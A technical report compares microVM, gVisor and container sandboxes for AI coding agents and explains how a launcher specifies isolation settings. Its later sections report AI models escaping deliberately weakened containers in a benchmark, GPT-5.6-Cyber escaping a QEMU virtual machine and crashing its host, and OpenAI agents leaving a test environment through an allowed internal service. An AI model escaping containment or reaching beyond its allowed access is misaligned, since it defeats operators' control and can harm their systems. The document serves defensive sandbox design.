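Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, and released it as open source in 2018. Firecracker is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU. The 2020 version emulated a network card, disks, a serial port and a minimal keyboard controller. Firecracker has since added a few devices, including a source of random numbers. It has no BIOS and loads a Linux kernel directly.

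Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, whose configuration sets the guest's memory and number of processors. A runaway command can therefore exhaust the guest's memory but not the host's. Firecracker can also limit disk and network traffic. Agache and colleagues put those limits in the VMM because they don't trust the guest to limit itself.

Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer sets up a second barrier around the Firecracker process in case the guest takes control of it. According to CoCalc's copy of the jailer's documentation, the jailer creates a device file for KVM inside a private root directory and gives ownership of the file to an unprivileged account. It can then join a network namespace and create a process namespace, and finally it drops its privileges and starts Firecracker. In 2020 the accompanying seccomp filter allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their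 arguments, and 30 device-control commands. Containers are confined by the same kernel features, but Firecracker's filter can be far stricter because its developers know in advance what the program needs.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source agent sandbox whose first version starts Firecracker without the jailer, which Ghosh lists as a limitation. Firecracker's default seccomp filter still applies, but an attacker who took control of the Firecracker process would have the file permissions of the account running it.

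Tracekit Box gives the guest no network card. The guest communicates with the host over vsock, a channel that works without one and that Firecracker presents on the host side as a local socket, which a host program can read and write. Tracekit Box uses three vsock ports, one for commands, one for outgoing connections and one for start-up settings. The guest cannot send a network packet or look up a domain name on its own, and its only way out is through the host program. That program is therefore part of the boundary and has to treat every message from the guest as hostile. Tracekit Box limits each message to 1 MiB and parses it strictly.

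### Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun

Cloud Hypervisor shares much of its Rust code with Firecracker but supports a wider range of machines. Northflank's *firecracker vs cloud hypervisor* lists support for Microsoft's hypervisor as well as KVM, and for Windows guests as well as Linux. Northflank sells sandboxes that mainly use Cloud Hypervisor, so its comparison is not neutral. When Agache and colleagues tested Cloud Hypervisor in 2020, it booted slightly faster than Firecracker, but each of its processes used about 13 MB of memory beyond the guest's own, compared with 3 MB for Firecracker and 131 MB for QEMU.

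libkrun is a library. A program that loads it becomes the VMM, so a developer can add microVMs to a tool without managing a separate VMM program. The self-hosted sandbox microsandbox works this way.

The three VMMs also differ in how they restrict their own system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a seccomp filter on every Firecracker thread and on Cloud Hypervisor's worker threads but not its main one. They found none on any thread of the microsandbox process that contained libkrun. A guest that took control of that process could make any system call that the process's account and the host's other restrictions allowed. A launcher can add a filter from outside, but its developer has to know that one is missing.

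### gVisor's Sentry and Gofer

The Sentry has its own memory management and network stack. Like Firecracker, it runs with a seccomp filter on every thread. gVisor's OCI runtime, runsc, replaces runc, so Docker can start a gVisor container from the same image. gVisor can use KVM to intercept system calls, but it still isn't a microVM because it runs no guest Linux kernel and needs no virtual disk.

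Reimplementing Linux makes the Sentry less compatible with existing programs. On the machine Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, it reported several system calls as not implemented, including one that sets up io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing. Many programs fall back to an older method when io_uring is unavailable, but those without a fallback fail. Wang and Zheng single out build tools, some of which depend on fine details of Linux's behaviour. Agache and colleagues report finding no software that fails in a Firecracker microVM unless it needs particular hardware. They work for Amazon, which developed Firecracker, but the result is plausible because the guest runs real Linux.

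gVisor's speed depends on how often a program makes system calls. In the tests by Moebius and colleagues, a long calculation and a matrix multiplication took about the same time in a runc container, gVisor and a Firecracker microVM. gVisor was much slower at network work. It served a file at around 180 MiB per second, the lowest rate of any system tested, and could not handle more than 512 simultaneous requests. Coding agents install packages and compile projects, which means opening thousands of small files, so they are likely to notice this cost more than an agent that mainly runs calculations.

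### Start-up time and memory

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said in its launch announcement that a Firecracker microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds. "Firecracker: Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications" (2020) gives the same figure. It reports 500 starts, timed from the creation of the VMM process until the guest kernel launched its first program, using a kernel stripped of almost all drivers. With the standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel, a start took 900 milliseconds longer, partly because that kernel waited for old devices that Firecracker doesn't emulate. A network card added about 20 milliseconds. The launch figure therefore doesn't apply to microVMs that boot a general-purpose kernel.

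Moebius and colleagues measured the total delay before a small web program answered its first request, repeating each test 100 times on a compact Intel desktop. A single gVisor container running a Go program took about 656 milliseconds, roughly 30% longer than a Firecracker microVM. An ordinary Docker container was only slightly faster than the microVM.

| 2024 measurement | Docker with runc | Docker with gVisor | Firecracker with Linux |
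|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Go programs started together, average | 6.5 s | 7.5 s | 4.3 s |
| 100 Node.js programs started together, average | 6.4 s | 16.7 s | 5.9 s |
| Memory per idle Go program | 3.9 MiB | 24.7 MiB | About 50 MiB |
| Time to read a 50 MiB file | 87 ms | About 160 ms | 123 ms |

These results show that containers don't always start much faster than virtual machines. Docker does a lot of work for each container, and it slowed down more than Firecracker when many sandboxes started at once. But both sets of measurements are old, and neither shows how current versions perform.

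The 3 MB that Agache and colleagues report for Firecracker covers only the VMM process, while the table's figure of about 50 MiB also includes the guest kernel and the program. The operator has to provide memory for all three. Containers use much less because they share the host's kernel and its cached copies of files. At the table's rates, a thousand idle microVMs would need about 49 GiB and a thousand containers about 4 GiB. That difference matters to a hosting company but hardly at all to a developer who runs one sandbox on a laptop.

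Agents often wait longer for their tools than for the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times in existing code sandboxes to loading libraries and datasets, and shortens them by starting from saved memory snapshots that already contain those files. A faster VMM doesn't reduce this loading time.

### Containers that run in microVMs

"Container" can mean a way of packaging software or a way of isolating it, and only the second is an alternative to a microVM. A container image, which is the packaged software, can run on any kernel that supports its programs. Tracekit Box, for example, downloads an ordinary image, combines its layers into one disk and boots a Firecracker microVM from that disk.

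Kata Containers automates this for existing container tools by running each container in its own small virtual machine. Northflank uses it to start Cloud Hypervisor. Krun does the same with libkrun, and podman users can select it with one option, as in "podman run --runtime=krun". For a launcher that already calls podman, that option may be the only change needed to move from a shared kernel to a separate one.

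However, the sandbox then doesn't behave exactly like a container. According to a Fedora Magazine guide to running coding agents this way, krun's default memory and processor allocations are too small and may cause the kernel to kill the agent. The guide's example sets 4 GiB of memory and four processors. Krun also ignores the user specified in the image and always starts as root, so the guide's start-up script switches to an ordinary account before running the agent. Root in the guest has no direct authority over the host kernel, but it can change anything in the guest, and whoever built the image may have assumed the agent couldn't. In libkrun versions before 1.8, a bug stops the Enter key from working in coding agents.

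The guide recommends microVMs for agents but calls them "not a bulletproof boundary" and advises a full or cloud virtual machine for software that might be dangerous. A full virtual machine on the same computer isn't automatically stronger than a microVM, because it usually emulates more devices. A cloud machine has a clearer advantage because an escape from it doesn't reach the developer's own computer.

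One virtual machine can also hold many containers. Lambda's first design put each function in a container and each customer in a separate virtual machine, so a kernel flaw could expose a customer's other functions but not another customer's. Docker on a Mac runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine because macOS can't run them directly. The containers are separate from macOS but share a kernel with one another.

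### A usability study of five microVM sandboxes

Products with the same kind of boundary can differ greatly in how easy they are for developers to use. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs. He first surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents and 26 currently ran them in a sandbox. A third of the agent users worked in security, so the rate of sandbox use among developers in general is probably lower. Current and former sandbox users most often complained about setting up their tools again, getting network ports to work and sharing files with the host.

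Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 tests, nine on file sharing, five on networking and nine on setting up the environment. One test checked whether a 10 GB file reached the sandbox intact, and another checked whether an installed package survived a restart. A product passed if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

| | File sharing (9) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
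|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Docker Sandboxes is a separate, microVM-based product from the company behind Docker's containers. Prasakis developed SideKernel, chose the tests and ran them, and he acknowledges each of these as a source of bias. He fixed the pass criteria before testing, but the same complaints guided both SideKernel's design and the tests. The total depends on which tasks he included. Only SideKernel passed the two clipboard tests, and without them Docker Sandboxes would lead 19 to 17. The seven-point gap to the other three products is harder to explain by the choice of one or two tests, though Prasakis notes that Microsandbox and SmolVM mainly serve agents that developers control through code.

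No test attempted to break out of a sandbox, so the scores measure features, not security. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. Some features that earn a point also open a path through the sandbox boundary. For example, when a network port opens inside the sandbox, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac. This saves the developer a command, but Prasakis notes that it also lets a malicious agent offer a harmful service there.

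### Shared folders, displays and graphics processors

A developer usually wants the agent's changes to appear in the project immediately, so most of these products can share a host folder with the guest. SideKernel uses VirtioFS, which gives the guest access to real host files. A program on the host handles the guest's requests to open, rename and delete them. SideKernel shares the current folder automatically, and the separate kernel protects the files in it no better than a container would.

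For security reasons, Firecracker's developers removed an older file-sharing protocol and kept only virtual disks. Filesystems are large and complex, and a disk interface keeps the guest away from much of the host's filesystem code. Tracekit Box works within this limit by copying the project into the guest, leaving out credential files and the repository's history. When the job ends, it returns the changes as a patch and checks each file before writing it to the project. The developer doesn't see changes as they happen, which matters little for a task that needs no supervision, but the agent can't alter the original files while it runs.

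A display adds another device for the VMM to emulate, along with code that processes the images or drawing commands the guest sends. QEMU emulates video and audio devices, which Firecracker omits. Most coding agents need only text, so they can run without a display. An agent that has to test a graphical program can use a virtual screen inside the guest and send out screenshots, so the host handles only image files.

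Graphics processors are harder to replace, because an agent that trains or runs a model may need one. Firecracker launched without support for graphics, accelerators or direct access to hardware. A VMM that does support a graphics processor can pass the guest's commands to the host's graphics driver, but this exposes a large, complicated driver to untrusted code. The VMM can instead assign the whole device to the guest, which is faster and bypasses the host's driver. The guest then controls hardware that can read and write memory by itself, so the host has to restrict which memory the device can reach and reset the device before another guest uses it.

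## How much protection does each kind of isolation give?

Few researchers have compared the security of containers, user-space kernels and microVMs on the same machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did so in a May 2026 preprint, testing five products for running AI-generated code. Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor), E2B (Firecracker) and microsandbox (libkrun) use microVMs, gVisor is a user-space kernel, and Daytona uses runc containers. Most of the results favour a separate kernel, but some figures cover less than they appear to, and an escape in October 2026 contradicts one of the assumptions behind them.

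### The set-up

All five products ran on one rented server with an AMD processor and Linux 6.8. Andronchik and Lokhmakov created each sandbox with its default settings and assumed a single operator who trusts the machine but not the code. They gave no combined score because operators have different priorities. For example, an operator who fears a break-out may not mind if the code can identify the processor.

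Results under default settings show what an operator gets without extra work, but they reflect the choices of a product's developers as well as the strength of the isolation technique. Daytona's privileged mode is the clearest example, and an ordinary Docker container would probably do better on several of the measurements. The evidence comes from recorded system calls, small test programs run inside each sandbox, and public records of flaws and testing, and nobody tried to break out of the sandboxes.

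| Product | Kinds of host system call, trivial command | Kinds of host system call, Python job | Kinds of call the filter allows | Host details revealed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 5 | 8 | Unknown | 1 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | 13 | 13 | 55 | 0 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 22 | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 | 2 |
| Daytona (runc) | 57 | 62 | No filter | 10 |

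### Host system calls

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared how much each sandbox relies on the host kernel. They ran a trivial command and a small Python data-analysis job a hundred times each, and recorded which kinds of system call reached the host kernel.

The microVMs' counts hardly changed between the two jobs because the VMM makes the calls, not the program. gVisor's count rose from 33 to 41 because the Sentry relies on the host for some of the work. Daytona's count of 62 depends mainly on what the Python job needed, so a different program would give a different count.

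Only the number of different kinds of call is comparable across the products. During the Python job, gVisor made about 1.3 million calls in total and Firecracker made about 17,000, but a microVM handles most of the equivalent calls inside the guest, where they could not be recorded. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call the difference in totals an artefact of their method.

The recorded calls also come from normal operation. An attacker who controls the VMM or the Sentry can make any call its seccomp filter allows, which is 55 kinds for Firecracker and 84 for the Sentry. Microsandbox's process made only 25 kinds, fewer than the Sentry, but no filter limits it to those 25. Arrakis made the fewest calls, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not read the filter on Cloud Hypervisor's worker threads, so its limit is unknown. For an operator who expects a determined attacker, the filter's limit is a better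 guide than the recorded calls, and by that measure gVisor ranks ahead of microsandbox.

Some calls also reach far more kernel code than others. Cloud Hypervisor can access its disks through io_uring, where a single system call can request many kinds of operation, so its 8 calls may reach as much of the host kernel as Firecracker's 13. All three VMMs control their guests through one system call that passes many different commands to KVM, and KVM does some work for the guest without any system call. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, pointed out that nothing can confine KVM, because it is part of the host kernel. Counting system calls therefore misses much of the code that isolates a guest from its host.

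### Fourteen kernel features

Andronchik and Lokhmakov picked 14 kernel features that past exploits had used, such as io_uring and user namespaces, and tested whether a program inside each sandbox could reach them. The program could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 each in Microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis. If these counts ranked protection, Daytona's privileged container would rank level with Microsandbox's microVM and ahead of Arrakis's.

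The ranking fails because the features belong to different kernels. In Daytona, a program that reaches io_uring reaches the host kernel's code. In a microVM, it reaches the guest kernel's copy. A flaw there gives the attacker control of the guest, but the attacker must still get past KVM and the VMM to reach the host. In gVisor, the Sentry handles the call. Andronchik and Lokhmakov acknowledge that a program may reach a feature without being able to exploit it, and that the outcome depends on the kernel inside the sandbox, but they still rank all five products together.

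The count is doubtful even as a measure of how easily code can take over the guest. Arrakis and microsandbox run code as root by default, so that code has little need for an exploit to gain root in the guest. E2B's low count more likely comes from how its guest is configured. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute it to Firecracker's strict filter, but that filter restricts the VMM on the host and doesn't affect calls between a program and the guest kernel.

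The same mix-up affects a test of device commands. The three microVMs accepted nine of ten standard commands, while gVisor and Daytona accepted three. Andronchik and Lokhmakov interpret the microVMs' result as access to the host's drivers, but the guest kernel's own drivers normally handle such commands.

One of Arrakis's 12 features does concern the host. Programs in its default guest can use KVM to start nested virtual machines, which uses additional KVM code on the host. Operators who don't need nested virtual machines can disable support for them on the host.

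### Details of the host

Facts about the host help an attacker choose an exploit, and some of them identify the machine. Arrakis revealed the processor's model name because of a Cloud Hypervisor default that the operator can change. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the machine's product name because the Sentry doesn't replace either with its own value. On a cloud server, the product name can show which company runs the machine.

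Among Daytona's ten details, the kernel version and the processor's microcode revision let code work out which security fixes the host lacks. The disk serial numbers let code in a new sandbox recognise the same machine. One of the ten appeared only in some runs, depending on which disks earlier sandboxes had left attached.

Small differences in leak counts mean little. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that Arrakis's single leak doesn't make it better isolated than gVisor with two, because Arrakis's leak comes from a setting and gVisor's come from missing code. The 28 checks also covered only information that describes the host, so a sandbox with zero leaks could still expose an access token in a project directory that the operator had mounted.

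### Published flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched public databases for security flaws in the five isolation programs, covering the 24 months to 20 May 2026, and sorted the flaws by possible effect. The escapes in the table include potential ones, for which nobody had published a working attack.

| Program | Published flaws | Escapes | Leaks of host information | Effects only inside the sandbox |
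|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are too small to rank the programs. If two equally flawed programs had six published flaws between them, chance would produce a split of 4 to 2 or more uneven about 69% of the time. Three of runc's four flaws were also published on the same day and were variants of one problem, so they are hardly separate events.

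Thirteen of the 16 published flaws in runc were escapes, while gVisor's only published escape dates from 2018. This is partly because runc's whole job is to set up the isolation boundary, so a serious mistake in it usually breaks that boundary. gVisor's Sentry also contains a network stack and other code in which a mistake may only leak information.

Both Firecracker flaws, one in the VMM and the other in the jailer, could affect the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's history of Firecracker lists a potential escape from before 2021, although they treat its record before these two flaws as clean.

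A container's boundary also includes the host kernel. The databases list about 3,500 Linux kernel flaws for the same period, more than 300 times as many as for the five programs together. Many of these are in drivers and features that a container cannot reach, but runc's total of four still leaves out most of a container's exposure. For microVMs, Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed that a host kernel flaw could lead to an escape only if the VMM also had a flaw.

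In October 2026 a security researcher disclosed a host-kernel flaw that allowed an escape from a Firecracker microVM without any flaw in Firecracker or KVM, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. Earlier coverage, such as Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, had attributed the flaw to KVM. The demonstration ran Firecracker as root and without the jailer, contrary to its intended use, and AWS said the flaw did not affect its own services. The only fix is to update the host kernel and restart.

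The faulty code handles network packets from guests, so a guest with no network card, such as Tracekit Box's, sends no packets through it. Leaving out a virtual device can therefore protect a host from undiscovered flaws, including flaws outside the VMM.

### Why libkrun has no published flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov left libkrun out of their ranking of flaw histories. It has about 72,000 lines of code, and a program of that size very likely has some flaws. Either few people have looked for them, or the developers have fixed some without announcing them. gVisor's developers, for example, released fixes for its four most recent flaws 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public.

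Andronchik and Lokhmakov think it more likely that nobody has looked, because they found no sign of fuzzing in libkrun's public code. Fuzzing means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs to see which make it fail. gVisor has the strongest fuzzing record, with a fuzzer that runs continuously and publishes its results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, which its automated checks compile but do not run. Runc has two, which run on OSS-Fuzz, an outside service for open-source projects. Firecracker's public code has a setting to help outside fuzzers but no fuzzer of its own.

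So none of the microVMs combines a hardware boundary with continuous public fuzzing. But Amazon may well fuzz Firecracker privately, and public fuzzing may miss important flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no evidence that a fuzzer had discovered any of the 11 published flaws, though they had only partial development histories for runc and Firecracker. A security team from another project, Qubes OS, reported Cloud Hypervisor's potential escape. The kernel flaw disclosed in October dates back to 2008, according to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, although developers fuzz the kernel continuously.

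The number of published flaws in a program also depends on how much it costs to search for them. iTnews reports that the team that made the October discovery used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and spent less than US$700. If searches are now that cheap, having few published flaws up to May 2026 is only weak evidence that a program will have few in the next two years.

### Side channels and other tenants

Andronchik and Lokhmakov excluded attacks between tenants (customers who share a machine) and side-channel attacks, in which code infers secrets from timing or other physical effects. They mention two studies of side channels. Weissman and colleagues tested processor attacks such as Spectre against Firecracker, and Dipta and colleagues identified activity in Docker, gVisor and Firecracker sandboxes from changes in processor frequency.

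The comparison leaves out other tenants, which makes little difference to a developer who runs one agent on a laptop. A hosting company needs more evidence, because a product could do well on every measurement and still let one customer learn about another. Many operators fall between the two. Someone who runs agents for two clients on one server has two tenants, even if she owns the machine and trusts it. Side channels can also matter with a single tenant if the host holds keys that the sandboxed code should never obtain.

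### Is a hardened container enough?

People disagree about what these results mean for an operator choosing an isolation method. Much open-source agent software uses Docker because it is fast and works with existing tools. A hardened container prevents most accidents, and a second kernel would add little protection against them.

This argument depends on someone hardening the container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from AISI and the University of Oxford, introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that test whether models can escape from containers with deliberately planted weaknesses. Leading models escaped from such containers, and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, came close to the maximum score. The benchmark doesn't show how often a model would escape from a container without those weaknesses.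 But its easiest tasks reproduce configuration mistakes that developers commonly make, and a finished product can weaken its containers too, as Daytona does by running them in privileged mode by default.

Marchand and colleagues ran every container in the benchmark inside a virtual machine because they expected escapes and wanted any model that got out to remain confined. An operator who runs code from strangers, or packages that may carry a kernel exploit, has a similar reason not to rely on the container alone.

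Containers are reasonable for an agent working on its user's own project, provided the host is up to date and the container can't reach anything irreplaceable. They are a weak choice for code that may be hostile, because they share the host's kernel.

### Does untrusted code need its own kernel?

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs customers' code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. It says "the microVM, not the container, is the security boundary", according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. In August 2026, Vercel offered rewards of up to $1 million to people who could break through that boundary.

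The comparison supports this choice because a microVM passes far fewer kinds of call to the host and leaks almost no information about it. The numbers don't measure how much safer this is, because nobody has measured how often attackers succeed against each kind of sandbox. The October escape, found through Vercel's programme, shows that the host kernel still matters, but it isn't a reason to prefer containers, which expose that kernel to many more kinds of request.

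gVisor makes the question less clear-cut. It runs no guest Linux kernel, but it has a strict filter, continuous fuzzing and no published escape in the two years Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined. A requirement for a separate Linux kernel would exclude gVisor but admit microsandbox, whose VMM runs without any filter. It would be better to require that untrusted code not call the host kernel directly, and then to examine how the operator has confined the program in between. The age of that program matters too, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found products that shipped engines more than a year old.

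### Can any single boundary hold?

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a test of an ordinary virtual machine by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2026. Dinaburg reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security work, escaped three times, though the first attempt crashed the host before it succeeded. He concludes that a "mere VM" can no longer be assumed to contain a sufficiently advanced agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees, writing "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), but he reports no tests of his own.

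That virtual machine ran on QEMU and was not a microVM. Dinaburg also tried Firecracker, which was the only environment the agent failed to escape, according to the tl;dr sec security newsletter issue *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* adds that the agent did lock up the host. Edera sells a competing form of isolation and uses the lock-up to argue that KVM remains a shared weakness. The lock-up still matters on a shared server, where a crash stops every customer's work. One agent's failure to escape is encouraging for Firecracker, but it doesn't show how other agents or longer attempts would fare.

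The conditions of the test favoured the agent. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf* that the model had reduced safeguards, was told to escape, and worked for about twelve hours without anyone intervening. Dinaburg rebooted the machine whenever the agent crashed it. The host ran an older Linux release with its protections against processor flaws switched off. Dinaburg also started the agent on the host and gave it remote access to the guest, so the agent may have learned details of the host that a microVM would have hidden from code running inside it.

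Cornelißen argues that an agent doing ordinary programming work would not attempt such an escape. That is probably true of most sessions, but an agent can attempt one without being told to. Cornelißen's article covers the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment while trying to complete a different task. They got out through an internal service that the environment allowed them to reach, so a stronger virtual machine would not have stopped them.

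The test therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the title of Dinaburg's article: a general-purpose virtual machine on a host with slow updates is not enough for an agent that can find and exploit flaws by itself. The test doesn't show that all boundaries are equally weak, and Dinaburg's own advice assumes they are not. According to CyberInsider's summary, he recommends Firecracker or similar systems built for isolation, with few devices, short runs, active monitoring, limited network access and credentials, and rapid host updates.

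For agents of this kind, the machine that runs the sandbox matters as much as the sandbox itself. If an agent escapes onto a dedicated machine with no valuable credentials and no route to the company's internal network, it gains little, and the operator can erase the machine.

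## What must a launcher specify when it calls an external isolator?

Docker, podman and bwrap have different defaults, so a launcher that leaves a setting unspecified gets a different sandbox from each. The launcher's developer can avoid this by defining a contract for requests and responses. Each request must declare the command and all its limits. The response must include the command's output, its exit status (the number a program returns when it ends, zero for success) and a statement of the isolation applied.

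The launcher's report of which sandbox it used matters because a command's output can look the same without one. For example, the output of passing tests doesn't show whether they could reach the network. If the launcher also returns "podman, no network, 512 MiB", the harness can reject a result from a weaker sandbox than it requested.

Suppose a model generates a tool call to run a project's tests, and the operator allows 60 seconds, 512 MiB of memory, no network access and one writable folder. The launcher's complete request to the isolator has eleven fields.

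| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Command | python3 -m pytest, as a list of arguments |
| Isolator | docker, podman or bwrap |
| Image or root filesystem | An image that contains Python and pytest |
| Readable paths | /home/dev/shop, which appears inside as /work |
| Writable paths | /home/dev/results, which appears inside as /out |
| Environment | TMPDIR=/out |
| User | The developer, number 1000 |
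| Network | None |
| Resource limits | 512 MiB of memory |
| Deadline | 60 seconds |
| Output limit | The last 1 MiB |

The model should supply only the command. The operator sets the other fields, because a model that could list its own writable folders would control the limits of its own sandbox.

### The fields of the request

The launcher should specify the command as a list of arguments rather than a line of text. A shell splits a line at spaces, so a folder called "old tests" becomes two arguments. A more serious problem arises if the launcher pastes the model's text into a docker command and gives the whole line to a shell on the host. Because characters such as semicolons have a special meaning to the shell, it may run part of the text itself, outside any sandbox. Agents do need pipes and other shell features, which the launcher can provide by running bash inside the sandbox and passing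 it the model's text as a single argument.

If the request doesn't name an isolator, the launcher uses whichever one the machine has. The tests may then run under podman with a system-call filter on one machine and under bwrap without one on another.

The image determines which Python and libraries the command uses. AISI warns that a tag such as python:3.12-bookworm can refer to a different image after the publisher releases an update. A digest, a hash of the image's contents, always refers to the same image, but the operator has to change it to receive security fixes. An image also has defaults, including environment variables, a user and an entry point. The entry point is a program that receives the command as its arguments, so if it is a script that ignores them, pytest never runs.

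By default, docker downloads an image if the machine doesn't have it. The daemon does this over the host's network before the container exists, so requesting no network for the container doesn't prevent the download, which can use up the 60 seconds. According to Docker, with the option "--pull never", a missing image causes an error instead.

In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a language model to translate OpenAI's Codex into Python and tested the result on 80 terminal tasks. Installing the translated agent changed the container's Python packages and broke tasks that needed the original ones. The agent's success rate rose from 35% to 45% after they gave it a separate Python environment and installed a search tool, but they made both changes in the same step, so the contribution of each is unknown.

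The request should list readable and writable paths separately, because one broad permission gives the tests write access to the project. Isolators handle missing paths differently. Docker's older -v option creates the missing folder on the host, so a misspelt project path gives the tests an empty folder. Docker's --mount and bwrap's --bind stop with an error. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, which runs a program inside bwrap on Linux, grants write access only to paths that already exist, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. A launcher can avoid these differences by checking that every path exists before it calls the isolator.

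The launcher must list which environment variables to pass, so that the command doesn't inherit the caller's access tokens. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* describes a launcher that starts an agent with an empty environment, adds a few fixed variables and lets the user name others. One of the fixed variables gives the location of the SSH agent, a program that uses the developer's login keys on request, so even a short list can let the code use those keys.

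If the request doesn't name a user, docker runs the command as the image's default user, which is often root. AISI's *Sandboxes*, a guide for people who add sandbox types to Inspect, says that a sandbox type that can't act as the requested user must raise an error before it reads or writes a file. Otherwise, a harness that fetches a file for the agent could read it as root and return something the agent had no permission to read.

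A container can lose its network block when someone changes an unrelated setting. If the user supplies no Compose file (Docker's format for describing a group of containers), Inspect generates one that blocks network access. A user who writes their own Compose file just to raise the memory limit replaces the generated file entirely. AISI notes that the container then has outgoing internet access unless the new file also blocks it.

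A launcher must specify what each resource limit covers as well as its value. If it sets only Docker's memory limit to 512 MiB, the container can also use 512 MiB of swap (disk space used as memory) if the host has it. The --memory-swap option limits memory and swap combined, so setting it to 512 MiB as well allows no swap. For processes, Docker's "nproc" setting counts all of a user's processes across containers. In Docker's own example, four containers run as the same user with a limit of three processes, and the fourth fails because the first three have used up the quota. The --pids-limit option counts each container's processes separately.

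The launcher must also specify when each deadline starts counting. NVIDIA's example for NeMo Gym, its agent-training software, allows a sandbox 300 seconds to become ready, limits its lifetime to 1,800 seconds, and gives a single command 60 seconds. If one 60-second timer covered both startup and the command, a slow start could make a working test suite appear to hang.

A launcher that limits output should specify which part to keep and how to report the truncation. Inspect keeps the end and still returns a successful result, so AISI warns that a harness that parses the output as structured data can't rely on an error to show that text is missing. Keeping the end works best for pytest, which prints its summary last, but a compiler's most useful error often comes first. Wang and Sengupta's version of Codex saves any output of more than 100,000 characters to disk and shows the model the beginning,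 the end and the file's location.

### The same request in docker, podman and bwrap

In the docker version, call-42 is a name the launcher chose and DIGEST stands for the image's hash. The line breaks are only for readability, because the launcher passes each item as a separate argument.

```
docker run --rm --name call-42 --pull never --log-driver none
  --network none --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m
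  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges
  --user 1000:1000 --env TMPDIR=/out --read-only
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/shop,dst=/work,readonly
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/results,dst=/out
  --workdir /work --entrypoint python3
  shop-tests@sha256:DIGEST
  -m pytest -p no:cacheprovider --junitxml=/out/report.xml
```

The --read-only option protects the image's files, and the second mount provides the writable folder. TMPDIR directs temporary files to that folder, because many tests fail if they can't create them. One option stops pytest from writing a cache into the read-only project, and the other saves a report in the writable folder. The command also removes root's remaining privileges, which these tests don't need.

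Docker has no option for setting the 60-second limit, so the launcher has to track the time itself. Docker's `--stop-timeout` only controls how long the daemon waits after a stop request before killing the container.

Besides the one writable folder requested, the container has a small writable area in memory for data that processes share. On older systems, a disk or folder mounted inside the project can also stay writable even if the project itself is mounted read-only. AISI therefore requires Docker Engine 25 and Linux 5.12 or later before Inspect will share a host folder read-only.

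Copying the docker command to podman unchanged would give a different result.

```
podman run --rm --name call-42 --pull never --log-driver none
  --network none --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m --timeout 60
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges
  --userns keep-id --env TMPDIR=/out --http-proxy=false
  --read-only --read-only-tmpfs=false
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/shop,dst=/work,readonly
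  --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/results,dst=/out
  --workdir /work --entrypoint python3
  shop-tests@sha256:DIGEST
  -m pytest -p no:cacheprovider --junitxml=/out/report.xml
```

The user option is the easiest to get wrong. In rootless podman, with the mapping shown earlier, user 1000 inside the container is user 100000 + (1000 − 1) = 100999 on the host. That user can't write to the developer's results folder, so the tests would fail for a reason unrelated to the code. The option `--userns keep-id` gives the developer the same user ID in the container as on the host.

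Podman's --read-only adds writable temporary folders such as /tmp unless the caller turns them off. Podman also copies the caller's proxy settings into the container by default, and these can include a password. Unlike docker, podman has its own time limit, which a monitor process on the host enforces. On systems where SELinux is active, such as Fedora, both podman and docker mounts need an option that relabels the files, or SELinux may stop the tests from reading them.

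Bwrap can't set a memory limit itself, so it needs a second program to do so. On a Linux system that uses systemd, systemd-run can start bwrap inside a cgroup with a memory limit.

```
systemd-run --user --scope --quiet
  --property=MemoryMax=512M --property=MemorySwapMax=0
  bwrap --unshare-all --die-with-parent --new-session
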